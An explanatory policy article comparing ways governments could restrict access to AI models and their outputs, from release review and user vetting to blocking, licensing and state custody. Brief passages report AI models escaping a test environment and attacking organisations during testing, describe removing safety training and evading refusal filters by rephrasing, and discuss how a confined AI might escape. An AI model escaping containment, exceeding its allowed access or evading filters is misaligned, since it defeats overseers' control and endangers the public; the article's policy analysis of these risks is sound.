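# Government control of access to AI outputs as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

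## What does it mean to restrict AI by controlling access to its outputs?

Governments that restrict access to artificial intelligence (AI) try to limit its dangers by making rules on who may use an existing system, for what purpose, or which of its outputs they may receive. Most proposals for limiting these dangers concentrate instead on the chips and data that a company needs to build a capable system. An output is anything an AI model produces for a user, whether text, code, a design, advice, or an action the model takes as an agent. An agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision.

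Such rules are meant to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or of lasting, society-wide loss of control. One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person deliberately does harm with an AI's help. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse similarly, leaving out accidents and incompetence. The other route is loss of control, in which an AI causes harm by acting against its operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop it.

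### Six points where a government could intervene

A government can step in at six points, from when chips are bought to when someone acts on an AI's answer: chips and data, training, weights, access, output and reliance.

Chips are the first point of control because large models need so many of them. They are part of compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Governments have mostly controlled chips through export controls, which legally require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign persons. In October 2022, the United States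 imposed wide-ranging export controls on AI chips bound for China. Governments can also control training data, since developers already filter the text they collect and can remove dangerous material before training starts.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. This gives the model a broad base of information. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and can teach it to refuse dangerous requests. "Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, but laws that regulate training often use the amount of compute as a stand-in for capability. California's Senate Bill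 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, which record the strength of the connections in the model's neural network. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone can download and run such an open-weight model without the developer's permission. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer that publishes its weights can no longer monitor how downloaded copies are used, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. People who have the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which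 researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of compute.

If the developer keeps the weights, people reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. A government might regulate this point of access by requiring user vetting, a check of a person's or organisation's identity and purpose before they can use the model. It might restrict a model to trusted partners, organisations approved to use a model that is unavailable to the public. Or it might require release approval, which means a developer may not offer a model until the government agrees. These rules do not necessarily cover internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model that it has not released.

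Rules on output govern what users can receive from a model once they have access to it. They matter because users can get much of what a model offers without having its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in American arms-export rules, put plain questions to models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that the law would probably treat as controlled military data in at least one category. The test was not designed to check whether the answers were correct, so it is better evidence that models give such answers than that the answers work. Developers can also use outputs to copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on a stronger model's answers.

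Finally, a government can restrict reliance, which means acting on AI outputs, whether or not one trusts them. It can leave a model open to everyone but refuse authorisation, the legal permission for an output to count in a decision such as a prescription. It can also limit its own reliance on AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress designate certain high-risk areas of government work and forbid the president to use AI in them without congressional approval.

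### How this differs from compute control and from criminal law

Access restriction proper works at the points of access and output. Toh and Jain draw the line against compute control clearly: how capable a system may become is one decision, and who may obtain a given capability, on what terms, is another. A limit on compute falls on the vaccine researcher and the poisoner alike, and it needs no judgement about either of them. An access rule tries to tell them apart, which is its attraction and also most of its difficulty. (The merits of the two come later.)

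Access restrictions apply before harm occurs and usually bind the supplier, whereas ordinary criminal law threatens to punish the person who does the harm. Many harmful uses of AI are already crimes; Lawfare mentions criminal impersonation, cyberattacks and the release of dangerous pathogens. The threat of punishment helps deter most crimes, but punishment is a poor remedy for an epidemic, and an attacker who expects to die in it may not fear prison. Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further in focusing on suppliers and argues for regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating models or uses. Such a law could include duties about access or leave them out.

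Acting early by restricting a capability may prevent more good use than bad. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think such restrictions are justified only when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

### One request, followed along the chain

A person with no laboratory affiliation might ask a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and make it spread more easily. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It remains hard to assess how much material barriers still hold novices back.

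A rule on chips stops this request only if it prevents every developer whose model the person could use from building one capable of answering. A rule on data is narrower. If developers remove the relevant virology from the training text, the model will answer both this person and a vaccine laboratory equally badly.

A training rule could require the developer to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The model would then refuse when asked directly, but a patient user may still get a harmful answer by rephrasing the request or breaking it into steps that look innocent.

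A ban on publishing a model's weights protects the other safeguards, although it does not itself screen what users ask. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and no provider can monitor that copy, control who uses it, or filter its outputs.

Vetting users before granting access would let in a virologist whose university vouches for her, and would block someone without such backing or send them to a weaker model. It would be less effective against a virologist with bad intentions.

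Under an output rule, people can use the model, but the provider screens their exchanges with it. One filter can check the question and another the draft answer. The provider can also keep records that allow police with a warrant to trace a text to its user. Filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. For example, Anderljung and Hazell report that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Classifiers may have improved in the years since, but a biology filter faces a harder version of the same problem, because a dangerous question and a medical one can use nearly the same words.

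A rule on reliance would bind a hospital or public laboratory that wanted to act on a model's advice, but it would hardly affect an attacker, who needs nobody's authorisation. Such rules therefore do little to prevent deliberate misuse by individuals. Any value they have must lie in keeping institutions from handing decisions to systems that may be wrong or out of control.

The person needs physical materials as well as instructions, which allows a further check outside the chain. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can screen what their customers ask for. Anderljung and Hazell make the same point about toxins, noting that much of the control regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention limits access to chemicals and their precursors rather than to information.

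### Structured access: the developer as gatekeeper

In AI policy, the idea of controlling a model at the point of use can be traced fairly clearly to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which named an arrangement in which people use a model through a controlled service while the developer keeps the weights. Researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings a laboratory should make public. Shevlane thought this was the wrong central question. Model weights are information, but they are also a tool when run on the right computer, and a developer can let people use the tool in some ways but not others without giving them the information.

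He argues that selective disclosure works poorly for software. Someone can share parts of a medical record and withhold others, but no amount of information about a working piece of software lets a user do only good things with it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Information also spreads from one recipient to the next, and whoever shared it cannot take it back.

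Structured access therefore needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may do what with the model. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that customers could access only through an interface. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could block customers who broke the rules.

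### When a government takes over the gate

Shevlane acknowledged the objection that this approach concentrates power in the hands of developers. Part of his answer was that governments could set standards for "what capabilities should be made available, in what form, to whom", much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He added that open release does not distribute power in the way people assume, because users can do as they like with the technology but have no say over what others do with it. Toh and Jain build on his ideas with a scheme that sorts AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with tighter conditions at each step. They want regulators such as national AI safety institutes to run the scheme instead of developers.

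The alcohol comparison leaves out a good deal, though. A customer refused by one company can try a competitor, but one refused by the state cannot lawfully do so within its jurisdiction. Officials may also judge risk differently from companies. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that companies defend their safeguards with probabilities (there probably won't be many ways around this filter, copying the model would take time), and that such answers will not satisfy an intelligence official or an alarmed politician. He expects each unsatisfying answer to produce another restriction. This is a forecast about temperament and incentives, but the incentives do differ, since a company loses revenue when it refuses a customer and an official generally does not.

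Governments that control access to frontier models also want to use them for their own armies, police and intelligence services. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that a 2026 executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Shevlane had suggested that structured access might deny AI to governments that wished to use it for political repression, but it offers much less protection if such a government controls the access.

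A government can also control access without publishing its rules. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes Washington's attempts to reclaim control of frontier AI in 2026 as relying heavily on economic coercion, with little regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* reports that the US process ran for about eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines, including a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. Shevlane's answer to the worry about concentrated power assumed that the public could hold the gatekeeper to account, and a government that keeps its criteria secret is not accountable in this way.

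### The claim that trust is an input

A more ambitious idea is for governments to limit trust in AI as well as access to it. No canonical essay or forum post sets out the argument, so this version is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author. An AI that only answers questions changes the world through the people who act on its answers, so it would have little effect if nobody believed it. Its power therefore depends on trust, a person's belief that its outputs are good enough to act on, somewhat as it depends on chips and data. Governments already ration chips. They could also limit trust by refusing authorisation, requiring warnings or restricting how far institutions may defer to a model, reducing AI's power without changing the technology itself.

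Most writing on the subject favors raising trust in AI, not lowering it. The security technologist Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, treats creating trust as a task of government. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) attributes public distrust of AI to the lack of enforceable rules, which implies that good regulation would raise trust. The most similar argument is in a forum post, *Would more dangerous AI be safer*, which asks whether people would rely less on AI if it had a less friendly manner or occasionally betrayed them. In that post, the designer lowers trust without any involvement from the state. The pathogen case also exposes a gap in the reconstructed argument, since an attacker may act on an answer he only half believes, and an agent with access to a bank account or a laboratory robot can act without anyone evaluating its output.

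## How could a government control who uses a model and what it answers?

A government can control access in roughly six ways. The lightest is to require a developer to let officials test a model before release, while the company still decides whether to release it. The heaviest is to keep the model in a government facility, where only officials may query it and a review body reads the answers before they leave the building. The options in between are release approval, user vetting, personal licences and required blocking of certain outputs. The options differ mainly in who decides, when, on what evidence, and what a developer or user can do after a refusal.

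### Review before release, without a veto

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a system of this kind for the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Its staff would study what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and then recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

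CAISI would have a statutory deadline. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would delay the whole requirement until CAISI has the expertise and capacity to carry it out. New versions of a model would need a fresh evaluation only above certain thresholds.

CAISI could not refuse anyone, so there would be nothing to appeal. A developer that disagreed with a recommendation could say so in public and release the model anyway. Pressure to follow the recommendation would have to come from elsewhere, such as from customers and journalists who read the findings, or from a court that might consider them after an accident. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to ban frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation from government devices. This would matter much more to a company with large government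 contracts than to one that sells mainly to the public.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's plan of the same title, Khan (2026) calls the deadline a weakness because the requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Congress could make the review optional in practice by underfunding the agency. Khan also notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would have to evaluate both, using methods developed with the companies it was evaluating. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did that first, working rules such as California's would disappear before the federal ones could function.

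Review without a veto could still be useful. An evaluator may find a danger that the developer missed, and most companies would presumably fix it. Officials would also learn of a new capability before the public had access to it. The system is weakest against a developer that knows about a serious risk and releases the model anyway, perhaps because a competitor is about to release something similar.

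### Release approval and recall

To stop such a developer, a government needs the power to veto a release. According to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said earlier in 2026 that the administration was considering an executive order under which AIs that might create vulnerabilities would reach the public only when "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

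The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, and the company has to supply the evidence, mostly from trials in patients. A delay at the FDA therefore keeps a medicine off the market, whereas OpenAI's plan would let a model through if the regulator were slow.

The White House's draft order departed from Hassett's analogy by making cooperation voluntary for AI companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. President Trump cancelled even this version an hour before the signing, three weeks after Hassett's remark, saying it might slow innovation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes the order he issued in June as also setting up "voluntary" oversight. However, the government soon forced a recall of Anthropic's models by other means.

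*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the history of beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, to argue against modeling AI regulation on the FDA. The FDA approved one of these drugs, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites expert estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. An AI approval agency could do similar harm by keeping a model from people who would use it to repair software or find treatments. However, these estimates leave out the deaths that slow approval prevented, and a regulator of catastrophic risk would worry most about a rare mistake that killed far more people than an ordinary delay.

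Approving models the way regulators approve drugs would also be difficult in practice. A drug trial tests one substance for one condition against an agreed measure of success, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and its abilities change when a customer connects it to new tools. An approval agency would need to decide which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept, and it would have no established test for loss of control.

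Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days after OpenAI's plan, would give the government more power than that plan would, though in a different form from drug approval. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the aim as authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The rules would cover developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

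These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of the other three worse. They would publish the results and bring in at least one outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish its own view.

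A government agency would then look for any of four faults:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

If the agency found a fault, it could seek a fine or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the fault. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

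Khan compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that fail. The comparison only partly holds, because an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas Anthropic does not ask developers to wait for the agency's permission, and the agency would often be acting on a model people were already using. Anthropic also presents these powers as options and says policymakers could start with something lighter.

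Several of the options protect developers from an overreaching agency. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of ordering one. In an emergency, it might get a provisional remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could challenge a remedy through fast-track judicial review. The agency might also be allowed to act only on the four listed faults, never on its own assessment of risk. It would then rely heavily on the outside evaluator, because it could not call a properly evaluated model too dangerous unless the evaluator or the developer had done so first. This would give companies a reason to look for lenient evaluators. Anthropic anticipates this problem and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, but it concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

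The two companies' plans differ most when an evaluator calls a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release the model and explain its decision, while Anthropic's would let a government agency go to court to stop it. OpenAI would have a government body test every covered model, but without the power to stop one. Anthropic would leave most testing to private evaluators, at least at first. Congress could combine OpenAI's government testing with Anthropic's court powers. It would also have reason to check both plans for self-interest, since each company is proposing rules for itself and its competitors. Khan observes that OpenAI's audits and evaluations could add costs for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare small companies those costs, but they would also exempt a small company that built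 a dangerous model cheaply.

### Powers already in force in Europe and China

*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask the provider to comply with its ordinary duties or to reduce a risk.

The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union. The article sets no such condition for requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although any request must be "necessary and appropriate". Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the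 case. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to the article from that year's amendments.

A recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product surveillance. Those rules require authorities to state their reasons and normally to hear the company before acting.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 but has not yet used them to keep a model off the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by 6 December it had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Formal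 investigations could open in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, so it asked them about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats them as the first test of the rules. This first case is about what models did inside the companies, so it may reveal little about how the Commission would handle a model that gives customers dangerous answers.

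China has controlled the release of AI services for longer, and uses its powers far more. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China but not to research or companies' internal systems (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, AGORA's English translation). According to the Library of Congress (2023), an early draft would have required every provider to undergo a security assessment before serving the public. The final version requires one only from services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which must also file their algorithms with the regulator.

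A provider files its algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and separately files the generative service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). Companies also enforce permit rules on each other. In July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked permits, according to a law-firm briefing (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

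The Cyberspace Administration of China regularly publishes counts of filed services. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, reports that 1,245 services had completed the filing by the end of October, 133 of them in September and October. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration, which is open to products that run on a model already on file. A developer that cannot get its own model filed can therefore build on another company's filed model. Every product must display its model's name and the filing or registration number so that users and app stores can check them.

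Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of the regulator's campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) describes a draft regulation that would require internet information services to get approval from the telecommunications authority. The draft, which was still open for consultation in July, also has a new section on AI services.

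China's experience suggests that a large state can screen more than a thousand AI services before release. It is weaker evidence that screening reduces catastrophic risk, because a service must file only if it can sway or mobilise the public. The rule therefore covers a chatbot that comments on the news but not a powerful biology model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

### Vetting users and sorting them into tiers

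User vetting gives different users different levels of access to a model, whereas rules on release treat them all alike. The provider or an official checks who the applicant is, where they work and what they want the model for, usually before their first request, and then assigns them to a tier. A member of the public might get answers on general biology, a university laboratory might get answers on detailed virology, and a hospital's security team might get a model that can find flaws in software.

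Companies already restrict who can use their models without being legally required to. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected technology companies because the model could find, and potentially exploit, software vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose the recipients itself, whereas in the US trusted-partner programme of 2026 the government helps choose them.

Chinese law requires a much simpler form of vetting. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, providers of "deep synthesis", a legal category for AI-generated content, must verify users' real identities through a phone number, identity card or similar credential. This helps the police trace someone after a crime but does little to prevent one, because the provider learns nothing about the user's purpose.

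Checking a user's purpose is harder, and providers would probably rely on institutions to vouch for people. That would work well for a professor at a large university but badly for an independent researcher, or for a laboratory in a country whose institutions the provider does not know. It would also miss a malicious employee with excellent references and someone who borrows a colleague's account.

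A refused applicant can send better documents or accept a lower tier. If every provider must apply the same government standard, a fair scheme would also need to give reasons for refusals and allow appeals to a reviewer who did not make the original decision. Under the safeguards in Anthropic's framework, developers can challenge a remedy in court, but a scientist who loses access because of that remedy has no comparable right.

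### A licence for each user

A personal licence would belong to the user and work with every provider. Advocates of an "AI driver's licence" want people to pass an online course on ethics and safe use, perhaps five to twelve hours long, before they can use an advanced system. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, and independent organisations would teach the course and issue licences. National governments would audit these organisations and penalise AI companies that served unlicensed users. There would be one class of licence, normally valid for life.

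The examiner would see only an identity document and a test result. The licence's advocates considered background checks, which Switzerland requires for firearm licences, but rejected them for now as slow, costly and unpopular. Without these checks, the licence would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, since someone planning to poison people could pass an ethics test as easily as anyone else. It might reduce carelessness, for instance by teaching people not to give an agent access to accounts it does not need. Its advocates accept that training users does not make the AI safe.

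They would require the licence for any system in the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act. That category is a poor fit because it depends largely on what a system is for. It covers software that screens job applicants, however modest its abilities, and could leave out a general-purpose chatbot with expert knowledge of virology. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would make more sense, but it would require measuring those capabilities.

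Someone who failed the test could study and retake it. Losing a licence would be much more serious, since it would shut a person out of every advanced model. This is the strongest argument for licensing but also a reason for caution, because many people could lose their livelihood along with their access. The advocates note that some licences, such as those for florists, have mainly kept out competitors and raised prices. They also expect some users to turn to foreign systems that do not require a licence.

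### Required blocking and logging

A government could instead leave a model open to everyone and require the provider to filter and log users' exchanges with it. Officials would list the forbidden subjects, and the provider would apply that list based only on the words of each exchange.

China requires providers of generative AI services to assess their services and submit the results when they file with the regulator. This requirement appears in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which was written to support the Interim Measures and is available in translation from AGORA. The document also lists 29 types of risk from "illegal and unhealthy information". The regulator can therefore judge a provider's safeguards before launch, but afterwards the provider makes the thousands of daily decisions about who uses the model and what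 it answers.

A list meant to prevent catastrophes could be much shorter. A filter can look for subjects such as biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, two of the dangers in Anthropic's framework. But a list of forbidden subjects would not catch loss of control, because an agent that copies itself to another computer may use the same commands as an engineer making a backup. The provider would have to monitor what the agent does and compare it with what the user asked for.

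Blocking can also happen without the user's knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes how Anthropic stopped its Fable model from helping with tasks relevant to building frontier language models. Fable passed such requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic at first planned not to tell the user. It reversed this decision after a backlash, with some critics suspecting that it wanted to hold back competitors. Users who do not know about a refusal cannot contest it, and may act on a worse answer thinking it came from the better model. A law on blocking could prevent this by requiring a visible notice.

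China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* require providers to handle complaints from the public. Users can also report services that break the rules. These rights seem better suited to someone who objects to what a service said than to someone who was refused an answer. In practice, most refused users will rephrase the question.

Logs help the provider notice when someone keeps doing this, or splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps. They help less if the person spreads the steps over several providers. Providers would have to pool their records to detect that, and some public or private body would then hold a searchable history of what a large part of the population had asked.

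### State custody

Under state custody, the government holds the model and outsiders cannot use it directly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States might run a centralized project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area, but takes no position on whether it should. The government might do so for security, since a RAND study cited in the paper found that developers may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

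In her design, Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the main decisions, especially whether to train a new model or allow an existing one to do more. The project would stop at set checkpoints and could continue only after its staff had made a positive case that continuing was safe. Technical staff and leaders could each call an emergency pause. One team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, separate staff would be responsible for reducing it, and internal auditors would examine the work of both.

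Bad news would need to travel quickly, so Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative argues the case of an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

These features govern how the project builds and runs its models. They do not settle how an answer gets out, and a model that designs vaccines is of little use if the designs stay in the building. A thought experiment about confining a hostile AI offers one procedure. The person who talks to the AI has no power to release anything, and can only take a short statement to a committee. The committee lets the statement through if every member agrees that it concerns nothing but the assigned task. To escape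 or spread a harmful idea, the AI would have to persuade several people with whom it cannot speak. (The original version also uses drugs to impair everyone's memory, which a real project is unlikely to copy.)

Having a committee review the model's answers might work for a paragraph of advice, but it would be very slow for a large computer program or a long series of protein designs. A committee also cannot reliably approve work it does not understand. Reviewers would be tempted to use a second AI to check the first, and would then have to decide how much to trust the second.

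An advantage of custody over rules for customers is that it can apply before a model has any customers. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a catastrophe could begin during training or internal deployment, when her board would already have authority. However, custody would severely disadvantage outsiders. A scientist could ask officials to put a question to the model, but would have no right to an answer unless Congress created that right. A company whose model the government had taken over could appeal for little except compensation or the model's return.

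### One question under three systems

Suppose three people ask which mutations would help a bird-flu virus spread among mammals. Public health laboratories need this information to recognise a dangerous strain, but an attacker might want it to make one. The first person is a virologist at a university, the second gives no name or employer, and the third works for a vaccine company in another country. Release rules would not distinguish between them, but the table shows how three of the other systems might.

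| | Tiered vetting | Chinese-style identity checks and blocking | State custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Gets a detailed answer once her university confirms her post and project | Meets the same filter as everyone else | Asks officials to submit the question and receives what the reviewers release |
| Anonymous user | Gets general biology or a refusal | Must give a phone or identity number, then meets the filter | Has no route to the model |
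| Foreign company | Depends on whether the vetter accepts foreign documents | Falls outside the rules if it does not use a public service in China | Probably needs an agreement between governments |

Vetting would serve the virologist best. A filter would not rely on her claim to be a virologist, so it might refuse her a routine answer, but it would also refuse a malicious colleague. Under custody, a reviewer could weigh both her credentials and the exact answer, but the review would cause a delay that might matter during an outbreak.

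Anonymous users lose something under all three systems. This is deliberate, but most people without an institution behind them are students, hobbyists and patients, and very few are attackers. Blocking restricts them least, because once they identify themselves they can still use the model for everything that is not on the list.

A foreign company that offers an AI service to the public in China has to file like a domestic provider. Apple, for example, extended the filing for its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The Interim Measures also allow the authorities to act against foreign services that break the rules. A foreign company that only wants to use a model has more freedom, because if it is denied access in one country, it can use a model in another or download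 an open-weight one.

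## How does controlling access compare with controlling compute or data?

Many researchers would rather control chips than access, largely because users can easily switch to a foreign or open-weight model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. The same properties are useful for judging how easily access and training data can be governed.

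### The four-property test

Compute is detectable, because the chips that train a frontier model fill data centres that draw a great deal of power and are hard to hide. It is also excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can measure how much a developer has and check the developer's reports. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. A few companies dominate AI chip design, fabrication, and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so a government can reach most of the industry through them.

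Data, algorithms and trained models are information. Anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. Sastry and colleagues conclude that all three are inherently difficult to control. The table extends their test to access and explains why data is difficult to control.

| Property | Compute | Training data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
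| Detectability | High for large clusters, which need buildings and power; low for a few chips | Low, because copying text leaves little trace | High on the provider's own servers, which can log every request; low for a downloaded copy |
| Excludability | High, although smugglers get some chips through | Low for anything on the public internet; higher for unpublished laboratory records | High while the developer keeps the weights; close to nil once they are public |
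| Quantifiability | High: inspectors can count chips and arithmetic operations | Partial: a developer can count words, but not how much danger a passage adds | Partial: a provider can count users and requests, but not how dangerous an answer is |
| Concentrated supply | High at several steps of chip production | Low: the text comes from millions of authors and websites | Moderate: few companies build frontier models, but open-weight developers follow within months |

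Access does well or badly on this test depending on who holds the weights. While the developer keeps them, access has much in common with compute. Sastry and colleagues count large-scale deployment as detectable along with training, and a company that serves millions of customers needs data centres that officials can find and inspect. Once the weights are public, an access rule has to restrain people who already have a copy, which is about as hard as recalling a text from the internet. (Whether trust could pass the same test is a question for later.)

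### What an access rule can do that a chip rule cannot

Officials have to set a limit on training compute before they know what the training will produce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues for controlling training, but accepts that nobody currently knows what capabilities a system will have before its developer trains it. In spring 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in long hacking tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Testers can find such a jump in a finished model, but it is much harder to predict from the number of chips. Officials can wait for the test results before they set a rule on access.

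Compute limits also go out of date. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, the limit in California's law. Two years later, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the slow rate, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> at the fast one. The estimates vary widely, but even the slow rate would put the model well under the original limit. A government could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to regulate more and more small companies and universities.

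A rule based on a model's tested capabilities does not need this kind of adjustment. But it would still have to cover a growing number of suppliers, because cheaper training lets more of them build equally capable models.

Access rules can also spare harmless uses, whereas a chip limit restricts everyone alike. For example, if a model can find flaws in software, a government could give banks and hospitals access first, then admit others once those institutions have fixed their systems. How well this works depends on the vetting, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

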